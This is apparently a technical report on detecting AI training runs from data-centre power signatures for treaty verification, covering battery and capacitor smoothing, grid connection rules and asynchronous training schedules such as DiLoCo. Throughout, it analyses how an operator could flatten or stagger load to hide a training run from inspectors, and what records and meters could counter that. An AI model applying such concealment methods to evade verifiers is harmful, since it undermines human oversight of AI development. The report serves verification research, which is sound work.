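Unlike a filler, which has to be ready before the power falls, the battery can smooth a drop that comes without warning. Jensen and colleagues scaled up readings from an H100 training job to a 40 MW cluster, and in that trace a computing fault cut the power at 194 MW per second. In their simulation, the battery turned this drop into a gradual decline. They are sceptical of rack batteries that depend on a software command, because rack telemetry can take up to a second to register a change.

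Software's one job in EasyRider is to correct drift in the battery's charge. The charge drifts because charging and discharging lose a little energy and small errors in the hardware add up. In one test it had risen to about 62% after a few hours. The software checked the level every five seconds, added small corrective currents and brought it back to 50% within about 20 minutes. If this software failed, the smoothing would continue at least until the charge reached one of its limits.

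### Storage on an 800-volt supply

Future sites may build storage into their power distribution systems. NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes a data centre that converts the grid's alternating current once, to 800 volts of direct current, and sends that to every rack. Storage in today's data centres connects to the alternating-current supply. With direct current throughout, designers could more easily put storage wherever it works best.

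NVIDIA expects a rack's power to move between about 30% and 100% of its maximum within milliseconds. Capacitors close to the racks would absorb swings that last from milliseconds to seconds. Batteries at the grid connection would handle changes over seconds to minutes, such as when a job starts or ends. The company gives no capacities, losses or lifetimes for either.

*Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews storage at every level from the chip to the grid and concludes that AI loads need all the levels working together. A site that followed this advice would weaken the beat and the ramps at several points between the chips and the meter, and an inspector would have to find every storage device to know how the signal had changed.

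### Site batteries and xAI's Colossus

The best-known site batteries are at Colossus, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2024 Musk complained that the site's power draw shifted by 10 to 20 MW several times a second during synchronous training. Tesla's *Battery Storage Applications at Data Centers* (2025), a presentation to the Texas grid operator, says that by May 2025 Colossus had 200,000 GPUs and drew about 250 MW. It lists load smoothing as one of the uses of the site's Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries. BigDATAwire (2025), citing the Greater Memphis Chamber, describes the same 150 MW battery system as backup power, though the system can presumably do both.

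Teslarati counts about 156 Megapacks at the site. If each holds 4 MWh, like the model in Tesla's presentation, together they hold 624 MWh. Even if the power of the whole 250 MW cluster fell by 80% once a second, smoothing each drop would take only about 12 kWh, less than 1/50,000 of that total. Capacity therefore does not limit how well the batteries smooth the swings, but delivering the right current at the right moment is difficult.

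Tesla claims to remove at least 70% of the variability. It says that a simple controller, which measures the load and then adjusts the battery's output, works for slow variations but reacts too late to fast ones. Tesla therefore adds grid-forming control, in which the battery's inverter holds the local voltage steady, much as a generator would. The battery and the grid then both respond at once to a sudden change in load, in proportions that depend on the impedance of each path. Because the grid always carries a share, part of the swing reaches the meter.

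### Why a few milliseconds matter

*Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (Lyu, Du and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 300 MW battery next to a training load that swings by 375 MW. When the battery received current measurements without delay, it cancelled the swings completely. With a delay of 9 to 11 milliseconds, it no longer smoothed the load effectively. A cycle on a 60 Hz grid lasts 16.7 milliseconds, so a 10-millisecond delay puts the battery's current more than half a cycle behind the load's.

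The researchers then added a predictor that estimates the present current from the delayed reading. The swing fell by 87.5%, to 47 MW, and the steepest ramp fell from 372 to 21 MW per second. Most of the original fluctuation lay between 0.1 and 5 Hz, and the battery removed 95% of it. With a delay of about 20 milliseconds, the swing fell by 80%, and for a different load that fluctuated mainly at around 5 Hz, it fell by 69%.

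The corrected battery also added fluctuations. In the first case, fluctuations between 10 and 30 Hz grew by about a quarter, and those between 30 and 60 Hz grew almost tenfold from a very low base. A fast meter might therefore detect traces of the battery's controller at a site where the beat had become faint. Lyu and colleagues also cite a supplier's estimate that a grid-forming battery can compensate for only 40 to 60% of the fluctuations, depending on the grid.

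Batteries also take time to respond once the command arrives. In *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations*, You, Lou and Yang (2026) simulated a 50 MW site with a 30 MW battery that took a quarter of a second to respond. The battery removed the slow part of the variation in power but left large spikes whenever a job changed phase. A 15 MW supercapacitor, which stores less energy but responded in 15 milliseconds, removed most of the spikes.

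The best results came from a controller that knew the load 0.64 seconds in advance. You et al. gave it the exact future load and did not test it with forecasting errors, so a real site would probably do worse. A real controller of this kind would need a short-term schedule of the training job, which an inspector could ask to see.

Mohammadi, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System*, combined a 40 MW battery with a 20 MW supercapacitor. Their simulated load varied between 75 and 160 MW, and the storage kept the draw from the grid mostly between 120 and 130 MW. The load included a regular 20 MW oscillation at 0.5 Hz, the frequency at which the simulated grid was most vulnerable. The controller targeted that frequency and cut the oscillation to less than 1 MW. A training run that oscillated at a different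 frequency would get only the general smoothing. The simulation used quarter-second time steps, which are too coarse to test millisecond delays like those that spoiled the first attempt by Lyu and colleagues.

### Losses and wear

Storage wastes little energy. The simulation by Mohammadi and colleagues assumes that a battery loses 3% when charging and 3% when discharging. At those rates, smoothing the 80% drop in the 100 MW cluster would waste about 1 MW on average, compared with 21 MW for a 90% power floor. Storage therefore barely affects an estimate of computation based on the monthly electricity bill, and an operator could not attribute 15 MW of unexplained consumption to storage losses.

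A small battery wears out much faster than a large one, because the same amount of energy passes through it each day. In the Colossus example, with an 80% drop every second, about 1,000 MWh would go in and out daily, or 1.6 times the capacity of the 624 MWh system. A battery that could power the 250 MW site for only five minutes, as in a typical backup supply, would move 48 times its capacity every day. Tesla, which sells the larger kind, gives a life of about one year for a five-minute battery used for smoothing and 20 years for a Megapack.

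| Store | Swings it handles | Capacity | Losses | Expected life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 shelf capacitors | Tens of milliseconds, or up to a second if shallow | 65 J per GPU | NVIDIA gives no figure | NVIDIA gives no figure |
| EasyRider rack battery | Milliseconds to about 30 seconds | At least 11 Wh for a 1,000 W chip | 19% less energy than a software filler in one test | About 10 to 60 years, from an ageing model |
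| Site supercapacitor | Tens of milliseconds to seconds | 0.05 to 0.27 MWh in the simulations | 2% each way, assumed | A quarter of the battery's wear cost per MWh, assumed |
| Site battery | About a second to hours, faster with good control | 4 MWh per Megapack | 3% each way, assumed | 20 years, according to Tesla |

EasyRider's wide range of battery lifetimes comes from two training traces, and the trace with deeper and more frequent power swings gives the shorter life. Smoothing uses less than 1% of the battery's capacity, and Jensen and colleagues cite studies in which such shallow cycles aged batteries far more slowly than full cycles did. They measured their 19% energy saving on the two old GPUs, and much of it came from the filler's warm-up period, so it is weak evidence for what a large cluster would save. The prototype cost about $0.35 per watt, which the team estimates is under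 1.25% of the price of a GB200 rack at that scale.

### Where the swing remains

The chips draw power in the same pattern whether or not there is a capacitor or battery between them and the grid. NVIDIA says that in the GB300, the wiring inside the rack tolerates the fluctuations and the capacitors only change what the grid has to supply. With EasyRider, power still fluctuates between the battery and the chips. With a site battery, it fluctuates throughout the data centre's internal distribution, which Jensen and colleagues consider a defect because it strains the equipment there. An inspector can therefore measure the fluctuations on many more cables with a site battery than with EasyRider.

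The training pattern also appears in the current on the store's own cable. If the grid supplies constant power, the store must make up the difference between that constant and what the chips draw. In the 100 MW cluster with the 80% drop, the store would discharge at 24 MW for 0.7 seconds and charge at 56 MW for 0.3 seconds in each training step. The better the smoothing, the more closely the current on this cable matches the training pattern.

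A board-level probe would sit downstream of every energy store in the table. Only the capacitors on the board and on the chip itself would be beyond it. According to the review of storage from chip to grid, these act over milliseconds at most, far too briefly to fill a dip of a third of a second.

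## Grid connection rules that require a steady load

Storage and filler change what a meter at the grid connection records. Grid companies and their regulators are writing rules for large data centres. These rules can give an operator a legitimate reason for a flat power curve, and can also require the operator to hand over records that an inspector would want.

### What a repeated swing does to a grid

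Power lines link a grid's generators somewhat like springs. After a disturbance, the generators speed up and slow down relative to one another at certain natural frequencies. Damping, the grid's tendency to absorb this motion, brings them back into step. A load that pulses near one of those frequencies adds energy to the motion in every cycle, so the swings grow until damping removes energy as fast as the load adds it. Engineers call this a forced oscillation.

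In a simple model with one natural frequency, a load pulsing at that frequency moves the generators 1/(2ζ) times as far as a constant change in load of the same size, where ζ is the damping ratio. This factor is 2 at a damping ratio of 25% and 12.5 at 4%.

The voltage near the site fluctuates with the load, which can make lamps flicker. A turbine cannot change its mechanical power much within a second, so each swing in load speeds up or slows down the generator's rotor and strains its shaft. According to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, large oscillations can also reduce the power that lines can carry, disconnect equipment or cause a blackout. Arc furnaces, smelters and particle accelerators caused similar problems decades ago.

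That paper, by researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of Toronto, tests how large a power swing a grid can take before it becomes unstable. In its smallest simulated grid, a 150 MW data centre spends half of each cycle at high power and half at low power. The researchers matched the cycle to the grid's natural frequency and increased the swing in steps, then repeated the test for grids of different short-circuit capacity, a measure of how firmly a grid holds its voltage. The weakest grid became unstable when the peak-to-trough swing rose from 140 to 160 MW, even though its damping ratio was about 25%.

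The researchers then cut the generator's damping to a tenth of its original value and tried other frequencies.

| Condition in the weakest grid | Largest swing it survived |
|---|---|
| Original damping, load at the natural frequency | 140 MW |
| A tenth of the damping, load at the natural frequency | 82 MW |
| A tenth of the damping, load 10% slower | 149 MW |
| A tenth of the damping, load 10% faster | 273 MW |

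The hypothetical 100 MW cluster with an 80% drop swings by 80 MW, just under the lowest of these limits. Its compute share of 0.7 gives it slightly more margin than the simulation's share of 0.5 would. The strongest component of a square wave that swings by S and stays high for a share c of each step has an amplitude of (2S/π) sin(πc). For an 80 MW swing, that is 41 MW at the cluster's share and 51 MW at the simulation's.

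A 10% change in frequency raised the limit by at least 80%, so an operator might protect the grid by changing the iteration cadence, which would leave the beat fully visible to an inspector. This remedy would be fragile, because the cadence in Ko and Zhu's model already varies by about 10% from step to step, and the most damaging frequency in the second simulated grid moved from 0.62 to 0.57 Hz as the swing grew. Cycles of about five and eight seconds also caused large oscillations in that grid, because a square wave contains components at three and five times its own frequency.

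In a third grid, the researchers put two data centres in the same area. When the two sites' power draw rose and fell together, the grid oscillation was roughly double what one site caused alone. When the second site started half a cycle later, the oscillation fell to about 3% of the single-site level. Staggering the sites would therefore nearly eliminate the grid oscillation while leaving each site's own power swing measurable, but the two training runs would have to stay about 0.9 seconds apart for weeks.

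These results all come from simulations with unsmoothed square waves, and the researchers deliberately chose weak versions of the first grid. The results support limits at vulnerable locations more strongly than a single national limit. The paper suggests that grid operators set a maximum swing for each location.

### Ramp limits, swing limits and ride-through

Grid rules can limit a site's power ramps or set a swing limit, which restricts repeated fluctuations within a band of frequencies. Ride-through rules require a site to stay connected through a brief grid fault and return to normal power soon afterwards.

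Only a limit on power swings directly targets the beat. Regulators have put ride-through rules, which require data centres to stay connected during brief grid faults, first because data centres that all switch to backup power at once can leave a grid with far too much generation. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, reports that data centres in Virginia shed about 3.8 GW on 22 July 2026 after a fault that the grid's protection had cleared as expected. PJM, the region's grid operator, called it the largest such event in its history, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026).

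The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, which become binding in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC says in its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that it has observed "significant oscillations" that occur within seconds. Its May 2026 guideline on large loads is non-binding. That month, NERC also sent grid companies an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). The actions in the alert are also non-binding, but the companies had to report by August on what they had done.

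Binding standards for computational loads are close. NERC told FERC in March that it should accelerate its plans (FERC, 2026). In July FERC made the timetable compulsory, with standards due by 31 December (Troutman Energy Report, 2026, *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks*). The standards passed NERC's final ballot in October and would cover computational loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). In an August presentation, the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy put FERC's approval in the first quarter of 2027 (Brinckman, 2026, *NERC Computational Load Standards*).

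These first standards, CLO-001 to CLO-003, would not themselves require a steady load. Meier explains that NERC left out technical limits that are still evolving or may vary by region. The August drafts require grid companies to write their own connection requirements for computational loads, which could include a limit on power swings. NERC's working group on large loads has proposed a further standard on ride-through. Its scope covers how a site behaves during and after faults, but does not mention the repeated swings of normal training.

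Texas already has binding rules. According to Brinckman, the state's 75 MW threshold for large loads comes from an ERCOT rule change, NPRR1234, and from Senate Bill 6, which put the threshold into state law in June 2025. The threshold applies to factories as well as data centres, and does not by itself limit ramps or swings. Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in the state, reports in *Large Load Risk* that ERCOT has since adopted NOGRR282, which sets voltage and frequency ride-through requirements for large computational loads.

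FERC also has a wider proceeding on connecting large loads, docket RM26-4. Texas RE's *Large Load Accelerated Action Plan* (2026) describes it as an advance notice of proposed rulemaking. FERC uses such notices to gather comments, and they are not binding. The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026), relying on another outlet's report, says a FERC official stated on 22 October that the commission was still looking at reforms to transmission service for large loads.

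Elsewhere, ramp limits are already in force. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compares nine grid operators and reports a limit of 10 MW per minute at AESO, in the Canadian province of Alberta, and of up to 60 MW per minute at Energinet, in Denmark. Both also require ride-through. TEPCO, which serves the Tokyo region, does not require it, and Japan is at an early stage of revising its grid code. In 2025, the association of European grid operators issued recommendations for large loads, which national operators may adopt in their own codes.

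| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's May alert | Grid companies had to reply, but the actions are voluntary | Data on ramps and better ride-through, with no cap on ramps or swings |
| NERC's CLO-001 to CLO-003 | Not yet binding | Models, operating data and recorders, with no cap on ramps or swings in the August drafts |
| ERCOT's NOGRR282 | Adopted | Ride-through |
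| FERC's docket RM26-4 | Reforms still under consideration in October | Nothing yet |
| AESO's rules | In force | Ramp limit and ride-through |
| Energinet's rules | In force | Ramp limit and ride-through |

A ramp limit's effect on the beat depends on how the grid company measures the ramp. Energinet's limit is 60 MW per minute, or 1 MW per second. If that applied at every instant, a dip lasting 0.3 seconds could be no deeper than 0.3 MW, but the 100 MW cluster in the milder example dips by 30 MW. If the company instead compares one-minute averages, the cluster complies without changing its beat, because it averages 91 MW in every minute.

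Ramp limits have a clearer effect on starts and stops. Under Alberta's limit of 10 MW per minute, the cluster would take ten minutes to reach 100 MW. An operator whose job stops nine times a day, as Llama 3's did, would have a good reason to keep idle chips drawing power through the shorter interruptions.

### How grid rules give cover

Where a connection agreement requires smoothing, or rewards it with a cheaper or faster connection, a flat load profile is weak evidence of concealment. Suppose every hidden training run smooths its load, and the odds that a site has a hidden run start at 1:100. If only one honest site in ten smooths its load, a flat profile multiplies those odds by ten, to 1:10. If nine in ten do, it multiplies them by only 1.1, to about 1:90.

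A treaty that banned smoothing to restore the signal would conflict with grid safety. In the weakest simulated grid with poor damping, an 80 MW swing left almost no margin before instability. A government would be right to refuse a treaty that required it to send such swings into its own grid, but a dishonest government could give the same reason for refusing.

Even sudden jumps in load may come to have a lawful explanation. In *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support*, Kim (2026) proposes deliberately starting or resuming training just after a grid fault. The extra load slows generators that would otherwise speed up and lose synchronisation with the grid. In simulations that included a model of the Korean grid, this raised the amount of power the threatened generators could safely supply. Kim assumed that the load could jump within about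 0.05 to 0.07 seconds and did not model how a real cluster would do this. An inspector could check such an explanation against the grid operator's records, which would also show a real fault.

The rules now in force justify less than an operator might claim. A Texas data centre could not cite its obligation to ride through faults as the reason it removed a one-second swing in its load, because a site can meet that obligation without removing the swing. It could, however, cite wear on its own equipment or the cost of a larger grid connection. Grid rules also apply to the load at the connection point, so they give an operator no reason to keep a verifier's meter away from the cables between the storage and the chips.

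### Records that the rules could create

Connection rules can also help an inspector, because grid companies need to know how a site will behave before they connect it. The alert and the draft standards call for several useful records, though few were compulsory by December 2026.

| Record | Basis | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Load model, including the expected use or behaviour of the computing equipment | CLO-001, awaiting approval | Grid planners |
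| Percentages of training, inference and other uses | NERC's alert, voluntary | Grid planners |
| Maximum ramp rates and backup-power settings | NERC's alert, voluntary | Grid planners |
| Commissioning tests at full load and no load | NERC's alert, voluntary | The transmission company |
| Fault and disturbance recordings | CLO-003, awaiting approval | The owner of the site's main transformer |
| Models of batteries that run in parallel with the grid | NERC's alert, voluntary | Grid planners |

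The declared use is the most unusual item, because an operator would be telling a grid planner what kind of computing its site does, for reasons unrelated to arms control. If the operator told the verifier something different, inspectors could pursue the contradiction. However, the checks in the August drafts concern electrical settings, and nobody would test whether a hall declared for inference served users.

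The declaration could also be out of date. CLO-001 requires new data at least every 13 months and after any "qualified change", which each regional planner defines. NERC recommends that the definition include repurposing a site for a significantly different application, such as turning a cryptocurrency mine into an AI training facility. A switch from serving to training on the same chips might not count as a qualified change. If it doesn't, a three-month training run could begin and end between two updates.

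Recorders rely less on what the operator says. The alert recommends continuous recording at lower resolution and triggered recording at higher resolution, and CLO-003 would require synchronised clocks. Synchronised recordings from several campuses could show whether their loads followed the same rhythm. But the recorders would be on the grid side of the main transformer, and therefore of the site's storage, so smoothing may already have removed that rhythm. A data centre that owns the transformer would also be responsible for the recorder and its data.

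Declarations of battery size are even less complete. A site battery that runs in parallel with the grid should appear in the planner's model if the grid company follows the alert. The alert's list of requested data also includes the settings of backup supplies, but not an inventory of the capacitors and small batteries inside racks, which can remove much of the beat before it reaches the building's main cables.

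Small sites fall outside the standards. Brinckman cites NERC's estimate that the 50 MW threshold would cover 86% of US data centre load expected by the end of 2027, compared with 80% at 75 MW. The remaining 14% is more than 11,000 MW. PJM's own registry uses the same 50 MW threshold. FERC approved the registry on 9 October, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*, and it will include each site's location and ramp schedule. That schedule probably describes how a site's demand will grow as it is built, so it would reveal little about individual training runs.

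An international inspector has no automatic right to any of these records. NERC protects confidential information in the replies to its alert and gives FERC only an anonymised summary. The detailed files stay with grid companies, planners and operators, and the host government would probably have to authorise their release. The gap may be wider in other countries that a treaty would need to cover, and none of the nine operators that Song and colleagues compare is in China.

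### What a treaty could ask for

A treaty could allow smoothing but require disclosure. Grid companies could send load models, declared uses and recordings straight to the verifier, which would make it harder for the operator to alter them. The parties could agree to this even if their domestic rules did not require such records. Operators could report within days any change from serving to training, and list every smoothing control and energy store between the grid and the chips, including those inside the racks. Inspectors could compare the list with the equipment on site and place a meter on the chip side of the storage.

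To check a declared amount of filler, inspectors would also need to know how deep the original dips were. They could measure this by having the operator turn off the filler and power floors on a small part of the cluster while the declared job runs. On 1% of the 100 MW cluster, even an 80% drop would change the load by only 0.8 MW, and the site's other smoothing equipment could stay on. The operator might still run a different job during the test, so inspectors would have to confirm that the chips were doing the declared work.

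## Training schedules that do not move in step

Filler, power floors and storage all compensate for a beat that the training job produces. Developers can also change the job's timing so that the beat is weaker to begin with. They have three ways of doing this:

- Communication overlap keeps the chips computing during part of the gradient exchange. All of them still follow one common step, but the dip is smaller.
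- Phase staggering starts separate jobs at different moments. Each job keeps its full dip, but the dips no longer coincide.
- Asynchronous or rarely synchronised training lets groups of chips work on the same model at their own pace, so the job has no common step.

### Overlapping communication with computation

A chip calculates its gradients layer by layer during the backward pass, so it can start sending the first ones while it calculates the rest. Le Roux Tardif (2026), in *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?*, points out that this overlap raises the chip's power during the exchange and so weakens the beat, but does not measure by how much.

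As a rough example, suppose the engineers of the hypothetical 100 MW cluster with an 80% drop overlap two thirds of the 0.3-second exchange with computation, without slowing either. The dip then lasts 0.1 seconds and the whole step 0.8 seconds. By the formula in the previous section, the strongest component of the beat falls from 41 MW to about 19 MW, and the cadence rises to 1.25 Hz. Average power rises from 76 to 90 MW because the chips spend less time waiting, and the run finishes in 20% less time.

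Developers therefore want as much overlap as possible, regardless of its effect on the grid or an inspector's readings. Overlap has not removed the beat at the largest sites, since Meta's engineers still needed their always-on filler. Even perfect overlap might leave a trace. Kimpson and colleagues trained on a single A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, with no other chips to exchange gradients with, and each step still changed its power by about 0.4%. Across a synchronous 100 MW cluster, the same variation would be about 0.4 MW.

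### Starting separate jobs at different times

The square-root rule for chips that dip at random moments also applies to whole jobs. Suppose a site divides its accelerators into K equal groups, and the power of each group fluctuates by s. If the groups move in step, the site's total power fluctuates by K × s. If their timing is independent, the variances (the squares of the fluctuations) add, and the total fluctuates by √(K × s²), or √K × s.

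In a cluster of fixed size, each group gets smaller as the number of groups, K, rises. If each group's power drops by 30%, that drop equals 30%/K of the cluster's total power. If the groups move in step, total power still swings by 30%. If their timing is independent, it swings by 30% × √K / K, or 30%/√K. For 16 groups, that is 30%/4, or 7.5%.

| Groups in a 100 MW cluster | Total swing, in step | Total swing, independent timing | Swing on one group's own cable |
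|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 MW | 30 MW | 30 MW of 100 MW |
| 4 | 30 MW | 15 MW | 7.5 MW of 25 MW |
| 16 | 30 MW | 7.5 MW | 1.9 MW of 6.25 MW |
| 64 | 30 MW | 3.75 MW | 0.47 MW of 1.56 MW |

Staggering the jobs changes when each group's power draw dips, which makes the total at the site meter flatter. Each group's draw still dips by 30% on its own cable, so an inspector who meters the groups separately sees each job's full cycle.

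The √K rule describes the typical fluctuation, but the extremes shrink less because several dips will sometimes coincide by chance. In *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing*, Zhu, Tian and Xu (2026) simulated a data centre that ran many training and fine-tuning jobs and drew about 15 MW on average. They compared three ways of launching the jobs: as early as possible, after a random delay of up to 4 seconds, and after a delay that a controller chose to make the dips cancel.

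| Launch rule | Mean square of fluctuations, 0.2–2 Hz | Standard deviation of power | Peak to trough |
|---|---|---|---|
| As early as possible | 0.79 MW² | 0.93 MW | 4.7 MW |
| Random delay | 0.26 MW² | 0.55 MW | 3.5 MW |
| Coordinated delay | 0.20 MW² | 0.49 MW | 3.2 MW |

Random delays alone cut the mean square by 67%, and coordination raised the reduction to 74%. The mean square exaggerates the improvement, because the corresponding amplitude fell by only about half and the peak-to-trough range by about a third. The method used no extra energy and delayed the start of jobs by only about 2 seconds on average.

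The benefit lasted through several minutes of observation, so the simulated jobs' step lengths must have been fairly constant. If the length of each step varied at random by 10%, as Ko and Zhu assume, a job's timing would be off by about a third of a step after ten steps. Carefully chosen offsets would soon become random, but jobs that happened to start together would also drift apart without deliberate staggering.

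A shared power cap could prevent that drift. When total demand exceeds the cap, the site's controller slows the chips that are computing but hardly affects those waiting for the network. In Le Roux Tardif's simulations, a fast controller pushed the jobs apart, and total demand fluctuated 16 to 35% less than with independent timing. A controller that reacted more than half a training step late could synchronize the jobs, which for 16 groups would bring back the full 30% swing. For steps of 2 to 6 seconds, the delay would have to exceed 1 to 3 seconds. Fast power caps respond in milliseconds, but a controller that reads its sensors infrequently might be that slow.

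Training jobs synchronize most easily when they are nearly identical. An operator could prevent this by running them at slightly different speeds. Le Roux Tardif estimates that this would reduce throughput by about the same percentage as the spread in speed, so a 5% spread would lose roughly 5%. These findings come from theory and simulation, with no data from a real facility.

Grid engineers have started to consider staggering jobs. The 2026 review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* lists staggered job admission as a possible control if a site's loads turn out to move together. Staggering can do little where one job dominates. Ko and Zhu assume that a site's main training run takes 90% of the AI load. On that assumption, the run's power draw on the 100 MW cluster would swing by 27 MW however the operator timed the other jobs.

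The operator cannot stagger the chips within an ordinary synchronous run either, because the next gradient exchange would bring them back into step. Developers have to change the training algorithm to let parts of one large run keep independent timing.

### DiLoCo and its successors

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is the best-known method of this kind. Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to train one model on groups of chips with slow connections between them. Each round has four steps:

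1. Every group receives a copy of the current model.
2. Each group trains its copy on its own share of the data for a set number of steps, which may be 100 or even 500. Chips within a group exchange gradients at every step, but the groups do not communicate.
3. Each group works out how far its parameters have moved. The system averages these movements over all M groups: Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m), where θ_start is the shared model and θ_m is group m's new version.
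4. An outer optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared model. It uses momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier updates.

During a round, nothing keeps the groups in step, so their beats should drift apart and their sum should grow roughly as √M. At the end of the round, all the groups wait for the exchange. With one-second steps and 500 steps per round, the whole site would pause about every eight minutes, and a slow meter might record the dip in power. When the groups resumed together, the one-second beat would return for a few steps before fading again. The pauses need not be evenly spaced, since *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the number of steps between exchanges.

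Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times. Training continues while a fragment is in transit, which should remove most of the pause. The groups still have to keep pace, so a slow one holds up the rest.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo team, 2026) describes a training method without that requirement. Each group sends fragments of its model to a central program, the syncer, in the background without waiting for a reply. The syncer can update the shared model with fragments from only one group, though it usually waits briefly for others to send theirs. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more data since their last update. A group that breaks down misses some updates and catches up later, while the others keep training.

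Most of the team's tests used eight groups. If the groups' timing is independent, a 30% drop in each would appear at the site meter as a swing of about 11%, and an 80% drop as about 28%. The beat would be weaker but still substantial. Each group is itself a small synchronous job, so a meter on its own cable would show the full dip. Kimpson and colleagues designed their facility-meter detector for synchronous training, so its detection rates do not automatically apply to a run like this.

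The method appears to reduce quality very little at the scales the team tested. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks with eight groups and 70.1 with ordinary training. On image benchmarks, it scored 58.8 with eight groups and 58.7 with ordinary training. The team reports similar performance for models of up to 9 billion parameters, and says the method compares more favourably with ordinary training as models grow. These are Google's tests of its own method, on roughly a thousand real chips. An earlier paper, *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), cites successful DiLoCo training at up to 10 billion parameters, with as little as 1/500 of the usual communication.

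Pushing the method further makes the model worse. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) explains that adding groups without adding data has this effect. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports the same for longer gaps between exchanges, because the copies drift further apart and their average becomes less useful for updating the model. An operator who wanted a flatter site load would need many groups and few exchanges, and both reduce what the run learns from its data. Deliberately irregular steps could also make the rhythm of each group's power draw harder to see, but they too impair learning.

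Decoupled DiLoCo also reports that loose timing can hurt model performance. On a mix of faster and slower chips, the average text score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 when the syncer proceeded as soon as any one group was ready, and the image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the grace period, the scores were 55.3 and 37.0.

A training run that shows up only faintly at the site's power meter still has to move its parameters between groups. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two machines with two A100s each. DiLoCo with 500 local steps cut the data sent between the machines from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The exchanges still produced regular bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second, compared with about 10 kB per second for serving text. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so an operator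 could falsify its readings, just as it could falsify the chips' telemetry.

### Reinforcement learning with generation alongside updates

Developers also use asynchronous schedules for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that improves skills such as reasoning. The model generates answers to a set of tasks, a scoring system rates them, and a learner adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In a synchronous schedule, as *DORA* (2026) explains, the learner cannot start until every answer in the batch is complete. A few long answers can therefore leave many chips idle.

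In the asynchronous version, which *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes, some workers generate answers continuously while the learner updates the model whenever enough answers have arrived. The learner then publishes the new parameters without stopping generation.

Generation takes most of the computing, according to *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), so a large part of the site's load is inference. Suppose generation uses 80 MW of a 100 MW site and the learner uses 20 MW. A 30% dip in the learner's power is then only 6% of the total, and the dips may come at uneven intervals if the learner sometimes has to wait for answers. The generating chips add irregular fluctuations, but by the √K rule these partly cancel at a large site with many independent serving systems, so the learner's dips could remain detectable.

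No measured power trace supports these estimates for DiLoCo or asynchronous reinforcement learning. Decoupled DiLoCo reports benchmark scores and the share of time spent on useful work, but no power data, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin recorded only network traffic. The estimates extend a model of synchronous training to jobs it was not designed for. A power recording of one such run, taken at both the site meter and a single group's cable, would be far better evidence.

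An inspector checking a declaration that a site only serves users may find reinforcement learning harder to recognise than DiLoCo. The inspector cannot tell from a power meter whether an answer is sent to a customer or used for training. The absence of a day-night rhythm might help reveal the training. Limits on network traffic may be less useful, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether such limits would stop reinforcement learning.

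The main technical limit is staleness. While a worker finishes a long answer, the learner may update the model several times, so the answer comes from an outdated version. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) finds that the lag builds up during generation and while finished answers wait for the learner, and that allowing a larger lag slows early learning. In the *GAC* (2026) experiments, synchronous training remained stable, but performance collapsed permanently at around step 220 with a lag of 8, 150 with a lag of 16, and 130 with a lag of 32.

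Developers can cap the lag or correct for it. The correction in *COPC* (2026) kept training stable on a search task where most competing asynchronous methods eventually collapsed. Its gains persisted at a lag of 64 steps, and it ran 1.7 times as fast as a standard synchronous method. The two papers used different set-ups, so their lag figures are not directly comparable, but staleness looks more like an engineering problem than a permanent barrier.

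### Why developers adopt these schedules

That 1.7-fold speed-up is reason enough for a developer to choose asynchronous reinforcement learning. DiLoCo and its successors suit developers whose chips are far apart, have slow connections or break down often. In the Decoupled DiLoCo paper's simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, ordinary training spent only 58% of the available time on useful work, even when it could continue without the failed chips. With the chips split into eight independent groups, the share was 88%. A verifier therefore cannot treat the choice of such a schedule as a sign of concealment.

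Developers have to weigh these gains against a good deal of engineering. The groups are at different points in the run at any moment, so no single step number describes the run's state. The Decoupled DiLoCo team had to build its own tools for saving a consistent checkpoint and for replaying a run to find faults. Developers may also have to retune the optimiser when they change the number of groups.

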